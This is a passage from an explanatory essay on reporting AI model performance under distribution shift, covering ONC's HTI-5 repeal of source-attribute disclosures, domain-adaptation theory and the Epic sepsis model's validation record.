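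HTI-5 covers much more than AI. It cuts 14 of the 60 requirements for certified health-record software and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The December 2025 proposal would have cut 34. ONC dropped many of its proposed cuts after hearing from the public, but it did not back down on the source attributes.

The rule also ends a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut \$1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, says this frees developers from federal certification audits of how they monitor models for drift. So the US government is dropping requirements for both the test results and the plan that supporters of asking want.

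### The agency's reasons

In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), ONC argued mainly that nobody seemed to use the attributes. Software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to engage with them while caring for patients. ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited an entry, or that the requirement had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when choosing tools.

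When ONC issued HTI-1, it expected better-informed hospitals to choose more accurate models, and estimated that better sepsis detection alone could save up to \$3 billion over ten years. It later wrote that it had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate AI.

Another complaint was that the rule was unfair to companies selling certified software. ONC can set conditions only for certified software, so a company selling a similar sepsis model outside the certification programme does not have to disclose anything. The seller of a certified product had to show users when results on outside data were missing. If buyers took that as a bad sign, the rule would have put the seller at a disadvantage to an uncertified rival that also had no such results but did not have to say so.

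ONC also cited burden, innovation and the change of president as reasons for the repeal. HTI-1 had referred to a 2023 executive order on trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order required agencies to revise actions taken under the old one if they conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the attributes more than six months before the 2023 order. The change in policy may explain the repeal, but it is irrelevant to whether the answers were useful.

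According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The evidence on whether hospitals used the attributes is thin. Hospitals had no duty to publish what they did with them, so public evidence would probably be lacking whether or not they read them. The developers could have counted how often users opened the entries, since their own software displayed them, but ONC's section on decision support cites no counts. Hospitals also first got the attributes at the start of 2025, and ONC published its proposal on 29 December that year, which is very early to declare that a ten-year forecast has failed.

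Much of the evidence also came from the companies the rule regulated. ONC relied on a letter from the trade association of health-record developers for two of its points, about busy clinicians and uncertified rivals. After the final rule came out, the association said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026). The association could be right about its customers, but it had an interest in what ONC decided.

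A better version of ONC's argument is about the burden of proof. A government that makes companies fill in 31 entries for every predictive tool should be able to point to some benefit. ONC could not, and its critics have had trouble doing so too.

The argument about other regulators is weaker. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the rule against discrimination. That rule offers little protection against drift, because a sepsis model that gets worse at the same rate for every group of patients doesn't obviously discriminate against anyone.

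The savings estimate needs care. ONC puts the value of HTI-5 at \$1.55 billion, and this figure has appeared beside the reasons for dropping the AI requirements. But it covers the whole rule, including changes to record exchange and other functions that have nothing to do with AI. It's also a sum over an unlimited future. Pennic reports annual savings of \$108.1 million from 2027 in perpetuity, discounted at 7% a year. The present value of a constant yearly sum $A$ that never ends, at discount rate $r$, is

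$$\frac{A}{r} = \frac{\$108.1\text{ million}}{0.07} \approx \$1.54\text{ billion}$$

which is the headline figure apart from a small difference in rounding or timing. The part of the \$108.1 million that comes from the AI requirements would be the relevant number, and one would then have to subtract whatever hospitals spend on finding out the same things for themselves.

### What the comments said

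According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes. Some argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers. A doctor on shift would not study how a developer validated its model, but the hospital's procurement staff, its safety team and the committee that approves AI tools would, perhaps only once, before the hospital buys anything. Similarly, few people read the declaration of conformity for their phone, but an importer or an inspector can.

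This is a good objection to counting how often clinicians opened the cards. It doesn't fully answer ONC's point, because ONC had also looked for evidence about administrators and about hospitals' decisions and found none.

A letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta, draws on an inquiry his office opened in August 2022 into how hospitals use commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally had little insight into how the vendor had built its models, and said important information was often behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

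Bonta also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered its March 2025 survey rated transparency important. The coalition has also tried its own model cards in 36 health systems.

This evidence shows a need for information more clearly than it shows that the federal cards met it. The California inquiry began more than two years before hospitals received the first source attributes, and the letter doesn't say how many hospitals gave each answer. Members of a coalition for responsible AI are also likely to call transparency important, which requires nothing of them. The letter doesn't include a case that would answer ONC, such as a hospital that, after reading a card, rejected a tool or tested it and found a fault.

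Bonta is more persuasive on the logic of the repeal. If hospitals struggle to use the cards, ONC could improve the cards instead of abolishing them. The federal anti-discrimination rule that ONC now points to requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age and similar characteristics as inputs. This is hard for a hospital that can't learn what a tool's inputs are. So one of the two regulators that ONC expects to take over from it depends on the kind of information that ONC has stopped requiring.

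The letter also disputes the complaint about uncertified rivals. Nearly all nonfederal general hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, so a condition of certification covers most of the market even if some sellers escape it. Bonta calls the alternative a "lowest common denominator" theory of regulation.

Hospitals can still ask, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to demand them again with every model update. A chain of forty hospitals could probably insist on this, but a rural hospital with 25 beds will more likely sign the vendor's contract.

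### Trade secrets

Suppliers have some fair reasons to withhold answers about drift. A description of the training data may reveal which hospitals or data brokers the supplier deals with, and a competitor could approach the same ones. A supplier that spent years collecting varied data would give away part of the benefit by describing it.

Publishing weaknesses can also help people who want to exploit them. Suppose a company sells a service for detecting card fraud and reports that its model misses half of all fraud involving a new type of gift card. The report would help honest buyers assess the service, but it would also help thieves choose which cards to target.

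These reasons apply to some FactSheet questions more than others. Answering the question about how training data compares with usage data is the most likely to reveal real secrets. An error rate at three outside hospitals may embarrass the company, but that doesn't make it a trade secret, since it reveals almost nothing about how to build the model. The fictional fingerprint supplier answered "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors for drift, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning that it checks a sample of matches each month.

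The need for secrecy is mostly a reason to limit who reads an answer. A supplier can show its fraud-detection results to a bank under a confidentiality agreement, and under the EU's AI Act, authorities already receive detailed test reports that are not published. However, limiting access prevents buyers from comparing suppliers side by side.

### False reassurance

A required answer may also do harm if it persuades buyers to skip a check they would otherwise have made. Some hospitals in the California inquiry relied on vendors' assurances, and buyers could rely on a required answer in the same way.

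Suppose a hospital can test a new tool for \$20,000. Installing a bad tool would cost it \$200,000, and the test catches every bad tool, so the hospital should test whenever it thinks the chance of a bad tool is above 10%. With no information, it puts the chance at 25%, so it would test. Then it reads a card with excellent results, lowers its estimate to 8%, and skips the test.

If the card is accurate and relevant, this is a sensible decision, because the expected loss is \$16,000 instead of the \$20,000 for the test. But suppose the results come from patients so different from this hospital's that they don't help predict how the tool will perform there. The true chance of a bad tool is then still 25% and the expected loss is \$50,000, so the hospital would have been better off without the card.

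So the harm depends on buyers trusting the card more than it deserves. Dishonest figures make this worse. Bonta's letter mentions the Texas Attorney General's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies over false claims to hospitals. The company, whose AI software summarises patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Bonta uses the case to argue for better cards, but it could equally be used to argue that a precise, unchecked number on an official form is worse than a blank.

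However, a supplier that leaves an answer blank can still advertise a performance figure. Pieces published its figure in marketing material, and without a standard form, hospitals would have had only that material. A form that requires the supplier to state which patients it tested its system on, and when, at least gives a careful reader grounds for doubt.

### Testing on the deployer's own data

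Those who would not rely on suppliers' answers need another way to protect patients and customers, and the best candidate is local validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model's performance will vary between places and over time. Patients differ between hospitals, and so do measurements, because hospitals use different equipment and record things differently. Both patients and measurements also change over time. Good results elsewhere, even several, therefore can't establish how a model will perform at a particular hospital.

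In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it and keep testing for as long as the model is in use, much as software companies continually test running systems. This would replace external validation, which means testing a model on data from somewhere other than where it was developed, and which companies were asked to report under HTI-1.

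A local test is a serious alternative to a FactSheet because it measures what the deployer cares about, the error on its own inputs. Nobody has to judge whether three hospitals in other states are similar enough. The hospital can repeat the test to detect changes in both its patients and the model. It also doesn't have to trust the supplier to be honest.

Van Calster and colleagues still see value in outside results. They want more validation studies, in more places, to learn how much performance varies. A supplier's record helps a buyer decide how much testing to do. If a sepsis model has done well at 30 varied hospitals, the buyer has good reason to expect it to do fairly well at the next one. If its results at those hospitals range from excellent to useless, a local test is urgent.

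Local testing also needs enough cases. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, and the hospital checks a model against the records of 500 patients, about ten of whom had sepsis. If the model caught seven, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 90%, which is too wide to show whether the model is good or terrible. With 100 sepsis cases and the same measured rate, the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%, but the hospital would need the records of about 5,000 patients to find that many cases. A hospital that admits 50,000 patients a year can collect those records in a little over five weeks, while one that admits 1,000 needs five years, and by then both the model and the patients will probably have changed.

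Small hospitals could pool their data, but someone has to collect and combine it. The supplier is often best placed to do this because it serves all of them. The hospitals would then still need to ask the supplier what it found.

An unannounced update makes a hospital's own test results out of date, just as it does the supplier's figures. The hospital can't retest after every update unless it knows when updates happen, so the questions about versions and dates are worth asking even if one thinks suppliers' accuracy figures are useless.

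Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what people can learn from a deployer's own records. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is trying out AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved about 58% of them, which brought the total approved to 84%. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

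The 58% isn't an error rate, since a system designed to pass every doubtful case to a person would produce many such reversals while working as intended. The figures also omit any requests that the AI wrongly approved and nobody reviewed. But a supplier could not have known the number before the programme started, and anyone who tracks it monthly could see a change.

### Whether suppliers answer when asked

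The record of voluntary documentation gives little support to the IBM team's trust in competition, especially on the questions that matter most for drift.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied the model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. Fewer than half of the models had a card, although those that did accounted for most downloads. About three-quarters of the developers who wrote cards filled in the section on training, but only around 15% filled in the section on evaluation and around 17% the one on limitations. The evaluation figure includes cards that reported any test results, so the share reporting results under distribution shift must be lower still.

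Many of these developers are hobbyists or students who give their models away, and a company selling to hospitals has more reason to write a good card. Still, as a sceptic would predict, people readily describe what they did but say much less about how well it works.

Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models then rose moderately. This suggests that detailed cards can attract users, but it doesn't show that users read the evaluation section or chose better models as a result.

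Large companies do not reliably do better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores major AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit information themselves. It fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may come from harder questions, because the researchers had revised their criteria. The spread between companies is more informative than the fall, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

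Public scoring of this kind puts pressure on companies, and some evidently respond to it. Others have sold their products successfully with very low scores, which suggests that buyers may not penalize companies for leaving questions unanswered, at least where a product is popular for other reasons.

IBM's score fits its history as the company that invented the FactSheet, but the FactSheet developed differently from what its inventors proposed. IBM turned it into a product, AI Factsheets, which is now part of its watsonx.governance software. A company uses the product to keep track of its own models, and the software collects many of the details automatically as staff build, test and deploy the models. The main readers are the company's own managers, risk officers and auditors. This is useful because a large bank may not know how many models it runs or who approved them. But the record is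 internal, so customers see it only if someone decides to share it.

None of this shows how suppliers behave when the law requires an answer. HTI-1 was a natural experiment on that question, and ONC could have counted how many entries contained results and how many said that information was unavailable. Its section on decision support gives no such count. Buyers would lose little from the repeal if most companies had left the outside test results blank, but if most had filled them in, ONC would be discarding data that voluntary schemes have rarely produced.

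### Whether buyers test for themselves

The case for leaving validation to deployers also assumes that deployers will do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 national survey used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

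About four in ten hospitals that used predictive models therefore had not checked the models' accuracy locally. The situation may be worse, because hospitals reported the figures themselves. A hospital that once compared a few dozen predictions with the records could truthfully say it had evaluated a model. Youssef and colleagues call for recurring validation, which is much more demanding.

ONC's later survey data are more encouraging. In 2024, around four in five hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy, and a similar share reported some evaluation after putting it into use. These shares seem to have been rising before the source attributes took effect in 2025, so hospitals don't need federally required documentation to start testing. This supports ONC's position, although the survey again gives little evidence of how good the tests were.

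The main difficulty, which averages hide, is that some hospitals are less able to test models than others. In the 2023 data, hospitals with high operating margins, members of larger health systems and hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate models locally. These hospitals have data scientists and the money to pay them. A poor independent hospital is more likely to buy a model and use it without testing it. It is also likely to be small, so it would probably have too few cases for a precise test even if it hired someone to run one.

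Nong and colleagues also found that 79% of the hospitals using predictive models got models from the developer of their health-record software. HTI-1 covered these developers, which weakens the complaint that the rule missed too much of the market. The finding also means that for a small hospital, one company often supplies both the records software and the model, and is the only party with enough data to test the model properly. From 28 December, the federal certification programme will not require that company to tell the hospital what it knows about the model.

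## What can be known about performance on data not yet seen

A supplier answering the FactSheet question about "different distributions" usually has a model, some test data with correct answers, and at best a sample of the customer's inputs without correct answers. To estimate the error rate at the customer's site from these, the supplier has to assume something about how the two sets of data differ.

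Suppose a phone app sorts photographs of wild mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its makers tested it in a valley where the pale mushrooms are edible and the dark ones poisonous, and it was right every time. The next valley to the north has the same two species. The valley to the south has two lookalike species, of which the dark one is edible and the pale one poisonous. Photographs from north and south look exactly alike, so the app scores 100% in the north and 0% in the south. Any method that estimates accuracy from only the app and the photographs receives the same input in both valleys, so it must give the same estimate. An estimate of 50% would be off by 50 points in each valley.

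More photographs wouldn't help. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about rival explanations that fit all the observations equally well, which they call "a limitation of what the evidence can establish". Correct answers would help, and in this case one correctly identified mushroom would be enough. Most real shifts are milder but pose the same problem. If the right answer had changed for a fifth of the photographs, the app would score 80%, and the photographs would still look the same.

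*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that predicting a model's accuracy on new data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible model for that data. Suppose someone knows everything about the old data, including the correct answers, and everything about the new inputs. They can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if their assumptions leave just one possibility for $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and correct answer. Anyone who knew that relation could also use it to build the best possible model for the new data.

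### A bound with one unknown term

There is a well-known upper limit on how much worse a model can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the data with known answers the source and the data the model will meet in use the target. For a classifier $h$ that chooses between two answers, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

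Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate on the target, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the source, which the supplier can measure.

The middle term measures how different the source and target inputs are. $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of rules from which training picked $h$, such as all the straight lines that could divide a chart in two. Any two rules in the family disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. Half the divergence $d$ is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of rules. Measuring this gap doesn't require correct answers, so the supplier can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier misclassifies 40% of each, half the divergence is $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and if it separates them perfectly, half the divergence is 1.

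The last term is the combined error of whichever single rule does best on both sets of data together:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be that best rule. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source inputs plus half the divergence. The rules can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

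In the mushroom example, the app makes no errors on the source and the inputs are identical everywhere, so the first two terms are zero in both valleys and the bound equals $\lambda$. In the north, $\lambda$ is also zero, and the bound correctly gives an error of zero. In the south, any rule that is right about a photograph from the test valley is wrong about the same photograph. A rule's error rates in the test valley and the south therefore add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound is 100%, which is also the app's actual error in the south.

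Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without correct answers from the target, because it includes a target error rate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes $\lambda$ as a measure of the capacity to adapt, and says that making the two sets of inputs more alike may not be enough if no rule does well on both. A supplier with enough target answers to estimate $\lambda$ could use them to test its own model directly, without the bound.

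The bound is also loose. Estimating the divergence from a sample adds another term, which grows with the flexibility of the family of rules. For straight-line rules that use 100 measurements, with 10,000 inputs from each side and 95% confidence, this term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is above an error rate of 100%. With a million inputs from each side, the term still adds more than 20 percentage points. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than straight-line rules. A supplier therefore can't use the bound to fill in a FactSheet, though it shows that anyone forecasting performance needs some reason to believe that the right answers haven't changed.

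### What an assumption buys

Under covariate shift, the old test results remain valid for each kind of input and only need new weights:

$$R_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}\, L(f(x),y)\right]$$

The fraction measures how much more common an input is in the target than in the source. The invented model errs on 2% of older customers and 20% of younger ones, and it was tested on nine older customers for every younger one. For a buyer with an even mix, each older customer in the test gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each younger one a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The reweighted error is 11%, which is the error rate the buyer would see.

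Reweighting works only if the test data include every kind of input that the buyer has. With no younger customers in the test, the formula divides by zero, and the supplier has no results for them. Having very few younger customers is almost as bad. If 10 of 1,000 test customers were younger, each would need a weight of 50, and by a standard formula the whole test would be about as informative as one on 40 equally weighted customers. The fictional fingerprint supplier tested office workers, so reweighting could not produce an error rate for bricklayers with cut hands.

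The calculation also requires the supplier's test inputs and the inputs the deployer sees in use, so the FactSheet question about comparing the two is more useful than it may look.

Under label shift, by contrast, the model's error rates among sick patients and among healthy patients stay the same. Suppose a model catches 80% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 patients when the disease becomes rarer.

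| | 20% are sick | 2% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 1,600 of 2,000 | 160 of 200 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 800 of 8,000 | 980 of 9,800 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 89.8% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 67% | 14% |

Accuracy goes up because the model is better at clearing healthy patients than at catching sick ones, and there are now more healthy patients. A supplier could truthfully report a small improvement while the nurses find that six alarms out of seven are false. (A model that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 98%.) The supplier would do better to report sensitivity and specificity, because a buyer who knows what share $\pi$ of its own patients are sick can then calculate

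$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

A buyer who doesn't know $\pi$ can estimate it from the share of all patients the model flags, $a = 0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, which gives $\pi = (a - 0.1)/0.7$. When 2% are sick, the model flags 11.4%, and the formula returns 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity of 90%. If the true specificity at this hospital were 89%, the same 11.4% would mean that only about 0.6% of patients were sick and that about 4% of alarms were correct.

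The choice of assumption matters even more. Suppose the deployer records only that the share of patients flagged has fallen from 24% to 11.4%. If the disease has become rarer, precision is 14%. If instead the hospital is getting fewer patients of the kind the model flags, but those patients are as likely to be sick as before, precision is still 67%. This second case is covariate shift, with the alarm as the only input. The deployer can't tell from the record of alarms which case applies. Garg and colleagues prove for a similar example that a method correct under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other. A supplier that forecasts performance from unlabelled data should therefore state which assumption it made, and why.

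### Testing named shifts and the worst group

A supplier can rely less on assumptions if it tests the model under a list of named shifts, as in the robustness card that Windmann and colleagues propose. The card also covers whether the model's uncertainty estimates remain reliable in each scenario. A scenario's distance from the training data is worth reporting separately from the model's performance, because distance doesn't always predict performance. A sensor that the model barely uses can give badly wrong readings with little effect on performance, and in the mushroom example the distance is zero but the error is 100%.

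Results like these record past tests, so they stay true whatever happens later. However, a simulated fault may be milder or simpler than a real one.

Another approach is to divide the test data into groups and report the worst result. The buyer's own error rate is the average of the group error rates $e_g$, weighted by the buyer's mix of customers $w_g$, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

$$R_{\text{buyer}} = \sum_g w_g\, e_g \le \max_g e_g$$

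The worst-group error gives the buyer an upper limit on overall error, even if the buyer doesn't know its own mix of customers. This limit is 20% for the invented model and 6% for the competitor introduced earlier, so a buyer who expects its customer base to change would have good reason to prefer the competitor. Like the weighted average, the limit fails under concept drift, and it also fails if the buyer has customers from a group that nobody tested.

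The group for which a model performs worst can also depend on which kind of error is measured. Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, sells a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The false-alarm rate was highest among patients over 69, where the model caught 67% of sepsis cases but also flagged about 32% of patients without sepsis. The model missed the largest share of sepsis cases among patients under 34, catching only 35%, though it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis.

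The figure for the youngest comes from only 54 cases, and results from groups this small can vary a lot by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% for everyone, and a supplier tests it on 20 groups of 50 people. By chance alone, the worst group will on average show an error rate between 18% and 19%. A supplier that reports the result for its worst group should also report how many groups it tested and how large they were.

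### Forecasts from regularities

Real shifts are often less severe than the one in the mushroom example, and researchers have found some regularities in them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image classifiers on old and new test data. Classifiers that were more accurate on the old data were usually more accurate on the new data too, and the results lay close to a straight line after rescaling. The link was weaker for some simulated image faults and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

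Where the pattern holds, an old test is a fair guide to which of two models will do better in a new setting, even if both do worse than before. It doesn't give their accuracy there unless someone has already fitted the line, which requires testing several other models on labelled data from the new setting. The ranking may be enough for a buyer comparing two suppliers, but a buyer deciding whether any model is safe enough needs the accuracy itself.

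Other methods estimate accuracy without correct answers for the new data, usually from the model's own confidence. Garg and colleagues propose one called Average Thresholded Confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the supplier's held-out data. The supplier finds the confidence level that 90% of the held-out cases exceed, say 0.7, and then runs the model on the customer's unlabelled inputs. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.7 on 75% of those inputs, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

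Garg and colleagues tried this on photographs, satellite images, product reviews and other data for which they had the correct answers. On most of the datasets, the estimates were off by an average of one to five percentage points. This is good enough to be useful, and considerably better than assuming the model is right as often as its confidence scores imply.

The estimates were much worse when the new data contained subtypes that were missing from training. For example, a model might learn the category "dog" from some breeds and then have to classify others. On four datasets of this kind, the estimates had an average error of 7 to 18 points, compared with 22 to 30 for the face-value method. Adjusting a method with labelled data from other shifts helped but did not solve the problem. On one of these datasets, it reduced a rival method's error from 24 points to 13.

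Garg and colleagues also prove that their method works in a simple case, where a model relies partly on a misleading clue and the clue becomes less reliable. But even a narrower range of inputs can make the method overestimate accuracy. It would also give the same answer in both mushroom valleys, because the app is equally confident in each. A supplier could reasonably publish such a figure if it labeled the figure an estimate and described the shifts on which it had checked the method. However, the method is weakest on unfamiliar populations, where a buyer most needs a forecast.

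### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is probably the best-known case of a model performing worse elsewhere than its supplier reported. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals later used it.

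Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

A team led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan tested the model at its own hospital, which was not one of the three. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

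Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis, the $y$ in the notation used earlier, differently, so the fall from around 0.8 to 0.63 can't be attributed solely to moving the model to a new hospital. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare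 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but thinks its definition isn't the one that matters to patients.

Measured performance also depends on which scores are counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to order tests or treatment for sepsis, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used clinicians' orders as inputs, so it seems to have mainly identified patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

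These figures differ by 0.40 with no change of hospital, patients or model. Epic's figures and Michigan's differed by at most 0.20, and Michigan's came from a new hospital and later years and used a new definition. Nobody can tell from the published numbers how much of that gap was due to distribution shift.

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022, revised to address these criticisms. Hospitals can now tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

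| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Correct alarms at that score | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four health systems, so in this case the ranking of the two models held across sites. Version 2 also largely kept its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so at one system it did about as well as Epic had originally reported.

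Clinicians at these hospitals could see the alerts, which may have made the alerts look more accurate than they were. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so they make the patient more likely to be counted as having it. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the hospitals had already been using version 1 and the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change.

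Epic's own tests of version 2 at three sites had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. As a forecast, this was quite good for Michigan and Oregon and too pessimistic for the others. Three sites are not many, however. If a new hospital is like a random draw from the same pool as $k$ tested ones, the chance that its result is the highest or lowest of them all is

$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

With three tested sites, performance at a new hospital has an even chance of falling outside the reported range. With 30, the chance is about 6%. Many hospitals are unlike the ones that suppliers test, and for them the range is even less reliable.

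Even with an accurate AUROC, a hospital would not have known where to set the model's alarm. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set it at 14 and Emory at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when it begins in hospital. The last column of the table is consistent with this, though four sites are too few to prove it.

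In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The definition with the highest AUROC did not give the highest precision, because fewer than half as many encounters met it as met the definition used in training.

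The mix of patients also affected the result. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients rarely have sepsis. The AUROC was only 0.75 for patients whom the hospital admitted from the emergency department, under the same definition that gave 0.89 overall. A hospital that plans to use the model on its wards needs the figure for admitted patients.

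Tuttle and colleagues used version 2 without local tuning and got an AUROC of 0.86, the top of Epic's range, when they took the highest score from the relevant period of each hospitalisation. When they instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one, a rate most hospitals would not tolerate for long. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how well the model separates patients who get sepsis from those who don't, while the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

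Epic could not have known in 2015 how its model would perform in Michigan in 2019. But it could have stated, next to the figure of 0.76 to 0.83, that its test identified sepsis from billing codes and timed the onset from the clinician's first action. A hospital that wanted to find cases before its doctors did would then have had good reason to test the model itself before using it.

### General-purpose models

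The sepsis model does one job and gives one kind of answer. A general-purpose language model may draft emails for one customer and answer tax questions for another, so it has no single distribution of inputs on which to state its expected performance.

Suppose a model makes serious errors in 2% of the emails it shortens and 25% of the tax questions it answers. A company that uses it for emails 95% of the time and for tax questions the rest will see serious errors in about 3% of its outputs. A tax adviser who uses it for emails 10% of the time and for tax questions the rest will see them in about 23%. The supplier could get almost any average in between by changing the mix of tasks it tests, and neither customer could work out their own error rate from that average alone.

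The supplier has to specify more than the task, because people ask for the same thing in different ways. An accountant will probably include details in a tax question that a first-time taxpayer leaves out, much as users in the medical experiment gave incomplete information. The supplier also has to define what counts as an error. The sepsis figure ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three official definitions, and the choice of definition for a good legal summary could well make a larger difference.

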